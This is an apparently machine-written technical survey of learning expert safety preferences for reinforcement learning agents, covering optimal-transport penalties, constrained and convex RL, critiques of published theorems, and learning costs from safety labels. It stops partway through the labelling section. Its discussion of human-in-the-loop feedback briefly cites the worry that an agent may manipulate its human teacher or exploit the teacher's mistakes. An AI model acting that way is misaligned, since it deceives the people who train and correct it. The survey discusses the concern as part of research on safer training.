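# Learning what experts consider safe while a reinforcement learning agent trains

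## What a safety preference distribution is and why one might learn it

A safety preference distribution is a probability distribution over the states of an environment that gives more weight to the states experts consider safer. It is used in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error while trying to keep them out of harm. The distribution serves as a target in training, which rewards the agent for doing its task and also encourages it to spend more time in the states with the most weight. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory* (Baheri, 2023) proposed this approach and called the distribution a "risk distribution", even though a high value marks a safe state. *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2024) tried a version of it in a small simulated world.

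In both papers, someone has to supply the distribution before training starts, and it then stays fixed. Supplying it is easy enough for a board of a few hundred squares. But a robot arm with ten joints and ten positions per joint has ten billion states, too many for an expert to go through one by one. This is why there is interest in learning the distribution from expert judgement while the agent trains.

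### Agents, policies and where they spend their time

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in a state (for a robot, say, its position), takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. Its return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

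Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to look for that policy. The program keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action, its current estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the entry towards what it has just observed:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y$$

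Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, $b$ ranges over the actions available there, $y$ is the new estimate from this step, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the entry is 4, the step brought a reward of −1, the best entry in the new state is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the entry moves halfway there, from 4 to 6. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability it takes a random one to keep exploring. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit as long as the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. This condition is a problem for safety because the pairs include those that send the robot down the stairs.

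A policy also determines where the agent spends its time. The visitation distribution gives the share of time in each state under a given policy. Baheri's papers use the stationary distribution, meaning the shares that the agent settles into in the long run wherever it started. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, use a discounted version in which early steps count for more:

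$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

If one records actions as well as states in this way, a policy's expected return is the average reward over its visitation distribution, divided by $1-\gamma$. A designer can therefore change an agent's behavior by working on its rewards or directly on the states it visits, and safe reinforcement learning has methods of both kinds.

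### Safety as a limit on cost

The more common approach leaves the reward alone and adds a separate account for danger. A cost function $c(s,a)$ attaches a charge to unsafe states or actions, for example 1 for every step beside the stairs and 0 elsewhere. The expected total of these charges under a policy is

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Constrained reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy among those that stay within a cost threshold $d$:

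$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe this as the standard formulation of the field, with room for several cost functions and a threshold for each.

The threshold applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still sometimes take unsafe steps. Say the agent can take a short route with one unsafe step or a long route with none, and $d$ is 0.2 (ignoring discounting). If the short route yields more reward, the best permitted policy takes it one time in five. An engineer who cannot accept even one unsafe step needs a stricter rule that holds at every time step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such rules are hard for a learning agent to satisfy and that engineers often enforce them with an outside mechanism,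 such as a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

To solve the constrained problem, many algorithms fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. Kushwaha and colleagues call the multiplier the "price" of violating the constraint. An action that earns 3 and incurs a cost of 1 is worth taking at a price of 2 and not worth taking at a price of 4. The algorithm finds the right price as it goes, by alternating between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

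$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

With a threshold of 2, a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and a policy whose expected cost is 5, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.3. When the expected cost falls to 1, the multiplier falls by 0.1 a round. This assumes someone has supplied the cost function $c$ and the threshold $d$.

### Safety as a distance between distributions

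A safety preference distribution makes it possible to compare where the agent goes with where the experts would like it to go, instead of adding up charges. The comparison uses optimal transport, which compares distributions by determining how mass should move (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*). A transport plan is any way of moving probability mass so that one distribution becomes the other. Safety methods built on transport use the plan with the lowest total cost, called the optimal plan, and that total is the transport cost.

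Take a corridor with three cells at positions 0, 1 and 2. The agent spends its time there in the proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The experts regard all three cells as equally safe, so the target is one third each. Moving mass costs the amount moved times the squared distance. It helps to cut the mass into 30 equal parcels. The agent has 15, 9 and 6 of them in the three cells, and the target calls for 10, 10 and 10. The cheapest plan moves five parcels from cell 0 to cell 1 and four from cell 1 to cell 2, and leaves the rest where they are:

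| | to cell 0 | to cell 1 | to cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from cell 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |
| from cell 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| from cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |

Each move covers a distance of 1, so the transport cost is 0.167 + 0.133 = 0.3. Its square root, about 0.55, is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

The algorithm in *Flow-based Alignment Approaches for Probability Measures in Different Spaces* (2019) finds this plan by sweeping from left to right. It fills the first cell's quota from the leftmost mass, carries the surplus to the next cell, and repeats. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) gives a short proof that no plan has a lower cost, for any cost that is a convex function of the difference in position. Suppose a plan moves one parcel from cell 0 to cell 2 and leaves another in cell 1. Their paths cross, and the total cost is 4 + 0 = 4. If the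 parcels swap destinations, the first goes to cell 1 and the second to cell 2, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping the destinations of a crossed pair never raises the cost, so one can repeat this until all the parcels stay in order.

If we use plain distance instead of squared distance, the crossed and uncrossed pairs both have a cost of 2, so the minimum-cost plan is no longer unique. This matters for any method that uses the individual cells of the plan. Zhu and colleagues point out more generally that the cost of moving mass between two states is a modelling choice, because it determines which states count as close. For example, two squares on either side of a thin wall are close together on the map, but the robot may have to travel far to get from one to the other.

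Transport's advantage over other measures is that it still works when the two distributions hardly overlap. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative that compares probabilities state by state, is infinite for two distributions each concentrated on a different point, however far apart the points are. Transport cost grows with the distance between them, so an agent that spends its early training entirely in the wrong part of the building gets some indication of how far off it is.

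Baheri turned this into a training objective by subtracting the transport cost $D$ between the visitation distribution $P_\pi$ and the safety preference distribution $P_{\text{safe}}$ from the expected return:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \lambda\, D(P_\pi, P_{\text{safe}})$$

The $\lambda$ in Baheri's objective resembles the Lagrange multiplier, but the designer chooses it beforehand and there is no threshold for it to enforce. A large enough reward can therefore always outweigh added danger.

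With a staircase beside cell 0, the experts score the three cells 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 for safety, and dividing by the total gives the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The agent behaves exactly as before, but its transport cost doubles to 0.6 because nine parcels now have to move one cell along at each end. If the experts had reversed the order and written (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the cost would be zero and the penalty would encourage the agent to keep lingering at the top of the stairs. Zhu and colleagues also warn that, with a poor safety prior, the penalty can push learning in the wrong direction.

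The example also shows two things that a distribution expresses badly, whether or not it is learned. First, scores of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.1 give the same distribution as 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, so an expert who thinks the whole corridor is dangerous and one who thinks most of it is fine produce the same target. Second, the target fixes proportions where most people would want to set limits. In the corridor without stairs, an agent that never leaves cell 1 has a transport cost of 0.667, more than double the original 0.3, although the experts called all three cells equally safe. A cost function of zero on all three cells would give that agent a cost of zero.

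### Three meanings of "distribution"

The safety preference distribution is a distribution over states. The weight of 0.5 on cell 2 measures how safe cell 2 is relative to the other cells, not uncertainty about how safe it is.

A designer who is unsure what the experts consider safe needs a distribution over hypotheses. Before hearing from them, the designer may think it 70% likely that they would call cell 0 unsafe and 30% likely that they would not. *Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that keep such a distribution over the unknown parameters of a reward function and revise it as observations come in. The distribution can stay wide for a long time because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, many different reward or cost functions can explain the same expert behaviour. If a careful operator keeps away from cell 0, the designer still can't tell whether the operator was avoiding the stairs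 or had nothing to do there.

The distribution can also be over people, as when seven of ten experts call cell 0 unsafe and three do not. Language model researchers had to deal with this kind early, because the people who rate a model's answers differ from each other and from its eventual users. Zhu and colleagues describe methods that treat the collected preferences as a nominal distribution and train for the worst case among nearby distributions, to allow for differences between raters, biased selection of raters and drift over time.

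The figure 0.7 could appear in all three places, and each would call for a different response. More evidence will usually reduce uncertainty about one expert's view, but it will not make a divided panel agree. A system that averages the panel's votes may give cell 0 an intermediate weight that none of the ten experts would endorse.

### The proposal to learn the distribution, and its rivals

Shahrooei and Baheri wrote that a primary limitation of their 2024 method is that it depends on an accurate safety preference distribution, because such a distribution "can be difficult to define and obtain in complex environments". They planned to explore learning the distribution during training, using online learning techniques or feedback from human experts.

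Shahrooei and Baheri's next paper, *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), drops the expert and steers the agent away from actions whose estimated values change a lot from one update to the next. This measures unpredictability, but a predictable action can still be harmful. The survey by Zhu and colleagues, which covers work up to about April 2026, describes only the 2023 and 2024 methods under safety through visitation, and both assume a distribution that someone specified beforehand. Most of the support for the proposal therefore has to come from related work, where the system more often learns a cost function or a classifier that sorts states into safe and unsafe. Here, "safety signal" means any such learned substitute for expert judgement, including the safety preference distribution.

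There are five main views on where the signal should come from:

- Experts write it down before training. This view is about a distribution over states and nothing else, and it treats doubt as something the experts resolve before they hand the numbers over.
- Experts label or compare the agent's behaviour between rounds of training. Their answers bear on a distribution over hypotheses, namely which safety signal they have in mind, though many methods keep only the hypothesis that fits best.
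- Experts intervene while the agent is acting. This too is about hypotheses, with the complication that an expert who does nothing may approve or may simply have looked away.
- A program updates the signal after every new piece of evidence, which is what online learning means. This is the closest reading of the 2024 proposal: a distribution over states, with a distribution over hypotheses behind it that never stops moving.
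- The system learns the signal from experts first and freezes it before the policy trains. The doubt about hypotheses has to come down to an acceptable level in advance, and from then on the agent faces a fixed target, as it does under the first view.

None of the five is inherently about the distribution over people, but that distribution arises in each of them as soon as a second expert answers.

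Part of the disagreement is about who chooses the states that experts judge. Experts who write their judgments before training have to foresee which states will matter. If they judge during training, the agent's behavior determines which states they see, and they may first judge a dangerous state only after the agent has reached it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an advantage of keeping a human involved, which is that the objective can adjust as the agent learns and its circumstances change. It also reports the worry that an agent may come to manipulate its human teacher or exploit the teacher's mistakes. If the signal is fixed before training, the agent has no teacher to manipulate, but it can still exploit any mistakes in the signal.

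There is also a technical dispute about whether a policy can learn properly from a signal that keeps changing. Each entry in a Q-learning table sums up the rewards and penalties the agent expects later. When the penalties change, the old entries are out of date until the agent revisits those states, and an agent that has learned to avoid a state may not revisit it for a long time.

All five views leave open how accurately experts can report what is safe, whose standard applies when they disagree, and how to tell whether a learned signal is right. The agent's transport cost does not settle the last question, because in the corridor with the stairs it was lowest when the experts had the safe and dangerous ends reversed.

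## The view that experts should write the distribution down before training

When experts write the distribution down before training, others can review it before the agent does anything. For example, the people who run a building can look at the number for each square of the floor plan, ask why the landing scores higher than the ramp, and keep the robot switched off until they agree with the numbers. An auditor can later check which version the robot trained on. If the numbers instead change with every round of feedback, the experts can only approve the procedure in advance, without knowing what numbers it will produce.

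A fixed target also helps during training. Experts can record that stairs are dangerous without watching the robot approach them. Engineers can compare two agents trained months apart by their transport cost to the same target, and most mathematical guarantees for this kind of learning assume a fixed objective.

Experts can write a rule that scores the states instead of scoring each one by hand. In their 2024 experiment, Shahrooei and Baheri scored all 225 squares of a grid by starting each at 1 and subtracting 0.3 for each adjacent border or obstacle. A similar rule could score the ten billion positions of a robot arm, but turning the scores into a distribution requires dividing them by their total, which a program would have to estimate by sampling. A rule is also easier to audit than a long table of scores. The main difficulty is finding a rule that gives sensible scores to states nobody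 thought about.

Researchers steered agents towards fixed distributions before they used the method for safety. *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief, 2018) added a transport term to the expected return and tested it on a hilly 7 by 10 grid, where the penalty for each move was 1 plus the height of the cell entered. The target distribution was the share of time the single best route spends in each cell. Over 12,000 episodes, agents drawn towards this target often found a route close to the best one, while agents trained on the reward alone often did not. Because the target contained the answer to the task, this is evidence of what a correct target can do, but not of how to get one.

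### From an objective to a learning rule

To maximise the expected return minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost with Q-learning, Baheri changed the new estimate after each step to

$$y = r - \lambda\, C(s) + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b), \qquad C(s) = D(P_\pi, P_{\text{safe}})$$

Baheri describes $C(s)$ as the transport cost from state $s$, but the right-hand side has no $s$ in it. It is the transport cost of the whole policy, so at any given moment the agent loses the same amount in every state, whatever action it takes.

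Suppose that amount is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In a task that never ends, every entry in the table eventually falls by 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. In a task that ends at a goal, the agent receives a penalty of 0.6 for each step. Ignoring discounting, the penalty adds up to 3 on a five-step route past the stairs and 5.4 on a nine-step route around them, so the update favors the route past the stairs. The problem is in the update, which gives no credit to the particular actions that lower the transport cost. The objective is not at fault here, since a policy that avoids the stairs can have a lower transport cost.

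Shahrooei and Baheri's algorithm does distinguish between actions, because it uses the individual cells of the transport plan. Write $T^*(s,s')$ for the mass that the cheapest plan moves from $s$ to $s'$, and $c(s,s')$ for the squared distance between them. The new estimate is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) + \beta\, T^*(s,s')\, c(s,s')$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The extra term is now a bonus for moving the way the plan moves mass. In the corridor with the staircase beside cell 0, the agent's proportions were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the target was (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The plan moves 0.3 from cell 0 to cell 1 and another 0.3 from cell 1 to cell 2. Each step away from the stairs therefore earns $0.3\beta$, and a step towards them earns nothing. Once the agent has collected the bonus for a step, the program sets it to zero, so that the agent can't profit by pacing back and forth.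 After each episode the program recalculates the visitation distribution and the plan.

This is a better rule than the 2023 one, but it only rewards moves that the agent can make in a single step. Suppose the agent spends all its time in cell 0 and the target puts all its weight on cell 2. The plan moves everything directly from cell 0 to cell 2, but the agent has to go through cell 1, so neither of its two steps earns a bonus. One reason for using transport was that it still guides an agent when its distribution and the target don't overlap, and here the update loses that guidance.

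Ties between plans are another problem. In a two-by-two block of squares, the agent's time might be divided between two diagonally opposite squares, with the target's weight on the other two. A plan that moves the mass horizontally is then as good as one that moves it vertically, so the solver's arbitrary choice between them determines which steps earn a bonus.

### The grid experiment

Shahrooei and Baheri tested the algorithm on a 15 by 15 grid with obstacles. The agent received −1 for an ordinary move, −10 for hitting an obstacle and 10 for reaching the goal. They ran their method and ordinary Q-learning for 500 episodes with five random seeds each. On average, their agent hit obstacles about 30% less often than the Q-learning agent. It also settled into a stable policy about 150 episodes sooner and learned more quickly to finish episodes in few steps.

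It also had a higher return, but the two agents' returns are not directly comparable. The reported return includes the transport bonus, which is never negative, and Shahrooei and Baheri say they expected a higher return for this reason. A fair comparison of the agents on the task would count only the task rewards for both.

The collision count doesn't have this problem, and it is the best evidence in the paper. Still, it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. One agent could tell from the scores which squares lie beside obstacles, while the ordinary agent had to find the obstacles by hitting them. An obvious further comparison would be a Q-learning agent that receives a plain penalty of 0.3 for each adjacent border or obstacle. If it did as well, the benefit would come from the scores and not from optimal transport. One map and five seeds are also weak evidence for a figure like 30%.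 And since a formula supplied the scores, the experiment doesn't show whether experts can write a good distribution for a place where the dangers are less obvious than walls.

Shahrooei and Baheri acknowledge that recalculating the plan after every episode takes a lot of computation. The plan is a table with 50,625 entries for 225 squares, and it would have 100 million entries for 10,000 states.

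### What the theorems prove

Baheri also offered four theorems to support the objective. The first is that the policy with the lowest transport cost is "safer", meaning that its visitation distribution is closer to the target. Closeness is measured by transport cost, so the theorem is true by definition, and it would still be true if the target's safe and dangerous ends were swapped. The second, that subtracting a penalty that is never negative cannot raise the best achievable value, is correct but has little bearing on safety.

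The third theorem has more content. It is that a larger $\lambda$ never leads to an optimal policy with a higher transport cost. Let $R_1$ and $D_1$ be the return and transport cost of the optimal policy for $\lambda_1$, and $R_2$ and $D_2$ those for a smaller $\lambda_2$. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own setting:

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 D_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 D_2, \qquad R_2 - \lambda_2 D_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 D_1$$

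Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

$$(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)(D_2 - D_1) \ge 0$$

so $D_1 \le D_2$. Baheri's printed proof slips. It drops a factor of $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ between two lines without explanation, and it ends by showing that one policy is at least as good as the optimal one, which is no contradiction because two policies can tie. The result holds anyway. It gives the designer a dial that works in a known direction, provided that the agent really maximises the objective, and neither of the two Q-learning rules guarantees that.

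The fourth theorem is false. Baheri claims that the policy with the lowest transport cost also makes the most visits to states "near" the target, meaning states from which mass can be spread into the target distribution at a cost of at most $\delta$. A counterexample has three cells at positions 0, 1 and 2, with a live cable across the middle one. The experts write the target (0.5, 0, 0.5). Starting from either end cell, half the mass stays put and half travels a distance of 2, at a cost of 0.5 × 2² = 2. Starting from the middle, each half travels a distance of 1, for a total cost of 1. If $\delta$ is 1, only the cell with the cable is near the target.

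If a passage joins the two end cells and the robot goes back and forth between them, it never enters the middle cell. Its visitation distribution matches the target perfectly, so its transport cost is zero. The policy with the lowest transport cost makes the fewest possible visits to states near the target.

Baheri's proof wrongly uses the triangle inequality to argue that the agent's transport cost over any finite period is at most its long-run value. Squared distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The step would fail with plain distance too, because a robot that starts far from the safe area has a higher transport cost at first than it does later.

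### Charging the agent for each state

A sounder way to turn the objective into a learning rule is to penalize the agent in each state by the amount the transport cost would change if the agent spent slightly more time there.

If the agent's proportions in the corridor with the stairs are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the transport cost to the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is 0.5. If the agent shifts a hundredth of its time from cell 0 to cell 2, the transport cost falls to 0.48. If it shifts a hundredth from cell 1 to cell 2 instead, the transport cost falls to 0.49. Relative to cell 2, time in cell 0 therefore adds 2 per unit to the transport cost, and time in cell 1 adds 1. These amounts differ from state to state and don't depend on whether the plan uses single steps.

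For larger problems the charges come from a second way of calculating the transport cost, known as its dual:

$$D(P_\pi, P_{\text{safe}}) = \max_{u,v}\ \sum_s P_\pi(s)\,u(s) + \sum_{s'} P_{\text{safe}}(s')\,v(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(s) + v(s') \le c(s,s')$$

The values of $u$ at the maximum are the penalties for each state. The agent trains on the reward $r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s)$, where $\lambda$ is rescaled to account for discounting. The program recalculates $u$ as the agent's behavior changes.

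This approach belongs to convex reinforcement learning, which minimises a convex function of the visitation distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where that function is linear. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues applied convex reinforcement learning to safety in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020), three years before Baheri's paper. They subtract a penalty on the visitation distribution from the expected return, and list Wasserstein distance among the possible penalties.

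Their algorithm also handles penalties with kinks, such as transport cost. At the earlier proportions of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), shifting a hundredth of the agent's time from cell 0 to cell 2 lowers the transport cost by 0.02, but shifting a hundredth the other way raises it by 0.04, so any charge between 2 and 4 for cell 0 is valid at that point. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of samples their method needs grows almost in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, but the method requires a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action the program picks. Their experiments, on a 10 by 10 grid, used other penalties, so they support the general approach more than the transport version.

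Even with the right charges, the agent can't keep training on the same ones until it is finished. With charges of 2, 1 and 0, the agent does best by moving to cell 2 and staying there. This raises the transport cost from 0.5 to 1.1, because half of the target's weight is on the other two cells. The recalculated charges then favor cell 0, at the top of the stairs, so the agent goes back.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is general. Any fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, but some convex objectives require a policy that randomises, so no fixed reward can replace them. The paper's method alternates between two algorithms. One sets the reward using the visitation distributions of earlier rounds, and the other trains a policy on that reward. The average of the visitation distributions approaches the optimum,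 and under the paper's assumptions the gap after $K$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

Randomisation is a particular problem for Q-learning. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, conclude that standard value-based methods, which include Q-learning, cannot be applied to such objectives. In the corridor, a robot that always takes the same action in the same cell ends up staying in one cell or moving back and forth between two. The best of these policies alternates between cells 1 and 2 and has a transport cost of 0.2. A robot that chooses its steps at random with suitable probabilities can reduce the cost to zero.

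Lin and colleagues also give guarantees for environments with too many states to list, such as those a robot arm works in. But these guarantees assume that the penalty for a state-action pair depends only on how often the agent uses that pair and, at most, a limited number of others. They don't apply to transport cost, where the penalty for a pair depends on how much mass is everywhere else.

Convex methods can also fix a weakness in Baheri's objective, which is that a large enough reward always outweighs the penalty. A designer can replace the penalty with a constraint that caps the transport cost, though the experts would then have to write down the cap as well as a distribution. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) reviews work of this kind, including an algorithm by Ying and colleagues with a bounded optimality gap and zero constraint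 violation in the convex case.

### How often to visit each safe state

A better algorithm makes the agent follow the target more closely, which is useful only if the target is worth following. In the corridor, a robot that matches the target perfectly spends a fifth of its time in cell 0, at the top of the stairs, while one that alternates between cells 1 and 2 never stands there. The experts gave cell 0 a weight of 0.2 because they considered it the least safe of the three cells, but the objective treats that weight as the share of time the robot should spend there.

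The quotas are as odd for safe states. On an empty 15 by 15 board, Shahrooei and Baheri's rule gives 1 to each of the 169 inner squares, 0.7 to each of the 52 edge squares and 0.4 to each of the 4 corners. These scores add up to 207, so each inner square has a normalised weight of about 0.0048. The goal square also scores 1 and gets almost the same weight. An agent that matched this target would wander over the whole board and spend less than half a percent of its time at the goal, whereas a shortest route from corner to corner visits 29 of the 225 squares. The agent in the experiment learned to reach the goal quickly, so the bonus evidently did not force it to match the target.

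Zhang and colleagues describe a penalty that avoids quotas. The experts name a set of safe states and a fraction $\delta$ of time that the agent may spend outside it. If $p$ is the share of time inside the set, the penalty is

$$-\log\left(p - (1-\delta)\right)$$

With $\delta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 3.2 when the agent spends 99% of its time in the set and 4.6 at 96%, and it grows without limit as the share falls towards 95%. The agent can divide its time among the safe states as the task requires. Zhang and colleagues also suggest naming several danger areas and penalising the agent for the one it visits most.

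Both options let experts inspect and agree on a list of safe states before training, which is the main advantage of a fixed target. However, they no longer grade states, because a square is either in the set or out of it. They also make the method similar to constrained reinforcement learning with a cost of 1 for every step outside the set. That may be enough for many tasks, and the experts would not need to write a full distribution.

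### Targets that no policy can reach

An agent is limited in how it can divide its time among states. Over the long run, it must enter each state as often as it leaves it, and it can make only the moves that the environment's rules allow. Zahavy and colleagues describe the achievable visitation distributions as a polytope, a flat-sided region defined by these constraints. A distribution written by experts may lie outside it.

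An unreachable target can be harmless. Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use a target with all its weight on the goal, which an agent can match only if it starts there. They measure the distance between two states by the expected number of steps from one to the other, so squares on either side of a wall count as far apart. They prove that minimising the transport cost with this distance gives the policy that reaches the goal in the fewest expected steps, so the agent does what its designers wanted by getting as close to the target as it can.

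Minimising the transport cost can favour an unsafe state when the safe states are in several places. In the example of three cells with the cable across the middle and the target (0.5, 0, 0.5), suppose that the robot has to choose one cell and park there. Parking at either end has a transport cost of 2. Parking on the cable has a transport cost of only 1, because the middle cell lies between the two safe ones, so the policy that minimises the transport cost picks the one cell to which the experts gave no weight. With plain distance, the transport cost is 1 for all three cells, and the objective still gives the robot no reason to avoid the cable. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the robot's distribution from the target would rule out the middle cell, because it is infinite whenever the robot spends time in a state with zero target weight.

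If the environment is small and its dynamics are known, engineers can solve a linear program to check whether a target distribution is achievable. They can also compute the closest achievable distribution and show it to the experts before training. This would catch the problem with the parking robot, and it fits the idea of auditing everything beforehand. But it requires a model of the environment, and agents often learn by trial and error because nobody has one.

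The environment may also change after the experts have finished. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on a map where one region had a reward of −5, and recorded its visitation distribution. They then raised the region's reward to 0 and trained a new agent with a penalty for departing from the old distribution. The new agent still avoided the region. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success because the agent retained a lesson from the past, and compare it to a mouse that still refuses food that was once electrified. But the mouse goes hungry, and an agent trained to match a fixed distribution would be equally slow to respond to a new danger.

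One answer is to write down a margin of error along with the target. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against the worst objective within a set of plausible ones, for example all those within a chosen distance of the best guess. Applied to a safety preference distribution, this would mean

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ D(P_\pi, P)$$

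where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of targets that the experts consider plausible. Such a margin can cover modest mistakes in the numbers. It is unlikely to help if the experts have the two ends of the corridor the wrong way round, unless they make the set so wide that it gives the agent little direction. The mathematics is also awkward. Liu and colleagues get their simpler guarantee when the objective is strongly concave in the uncertain part, whereas transport cost is convex in the target. Their method for the harder case promises only an approximate stationary point, and both guarantees assume an objective without kinks.

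### Predictability in place of expert judgment

The 2025 method of Shahrooei and Baheri, which needs no expert distribution, builds on SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each entry using the action the agent actually takes next. In each state the program converts the current values of the actions into shares that add up to 1, and does the same with the new estimates. It then finds a transport plan between the two sets of shares. For each action it takes the mass flowing out minus the mass flowing in, ignores the sign, and divides by the total transport distance for that state. The result is a risk indicator $U(s,a)$, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest value of

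$$Q(s,a) - \beta\,U(s,a)$$

In Shahrooei and Baheri's example with $\beta = 0.5$, one action has a value of 0.4 and an indicator of 0.62, and another has a value of 0.3 and an indicator of 0.37. Under ordinary SARSA, the agent chooses the first. With the risk term, their scores are about 0.09 and 0.11, so the agent chooses the second.

Optimal transport affects the indicator only through the total distance, which is the same for every action in the state. Whatever plan the program finds, the mass leaving an action minus the mass arriving equals the action's old share minus its new share, so this difference does not depend on the plan.

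The results are good in some settings. In a cliff-walking task with traps, the risk-averse agent averaged 21.74 failures across 50 seeds, compared with 72.74 for SARSA and 61.46 for Q-learning. Those are reductions of about 70% and 65%, although Shahrooei and Baheri give 35% and 30% in their text. In a navigation task where the rover could not see obstacles directly, collisions fell by only 5% in the easiest version. In the largest version, both agents had the same number of collisions, and the risk-averse agent's return was slightly lower.

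Shahrooei and Baheri also give a theorem that, for a large enough $\beta$, the agent spends less time in hazardous states than an ordinary agent does. The proof assumes that actions leading to hazards build up a large risk indicator. This is plausible when an action's outcome varies, as on a slippery floor. But if an action sends the robot down the stairs every time, the action's value soon settles and its risk indicator falls towards zero. In the cliff-walking task, the reward already included a penalty of 49 for going over the edge, which gave the agent a separate reason to stay away.

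## The view that experts should label or compare behaviour between training rounds

Many people who could not write a formula for dangerous driving can recognise a dangerous overtake when they see one. This is the main reason for asking experts to judge an agent's behaviour rather than describe safety beforehand. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that a written cost function for driving would have to cover every kind of risky lane change and overtake, and account for every vehicle and pedestrian nearby.

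The agent also generates the examples that experts judge. A robot arm may have ten billion positions, but it passes through only a small share of them while it learns, and experts need to judge only those. Because they do this between training rounds, they can replay recordings, and the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer in the middle of a movement. Experts don't need to be able to do the task themselves. However, the agent usually does something dangerous before they can label it unsafe, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a road.

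The approach goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). People compared pairs of trajectory segments, a program fitted a reward function to their choices, and the agent trained on that reward. Developers of language models later adopted the method on a large scale. The safety versions keep the task reward separate and learn a cost function from experts' safety labels, pairwise comparisons or both.

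### Learning costs from labelled segments

Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), alternates between collecting labels and training. In each round the agent runs its current policy, and an evaluator, either a person or a script, labels some of the trajectories in segments of $k$ steps. The evaluator labels every step when $k=1$ and gives one label per trajectory when $k$ is the episode length. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to be less consistent in judging how much danger is too much. RLSF then fits a cost function to all the labels so far and uses it to train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

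The difficulty is working out which states made a segment unsafe. Let $p(s,a)$ be the program's estimate of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ is safe. A segment is safe only if every step in it is, so its probability of being safe is the product

$$p(\text{segment}) = \prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$$

Maximising the likelihood of the labels, the obvious way to fit $p$, fails for long segments. If each of 500 steps has a 0.99 probability of being safe, the product of these probabilities is only 0.0066. The loss for a segment labelled unsafe is $-\log(1-\prod_t p(s_t,a_t))$, which is close to zero when the product is, so the label has almost no effect on training. When the product is close to 1, the slope of the loss becomes very large. Chirra and colleagues tried this loss and found that the gradients soon vanished or exploded.

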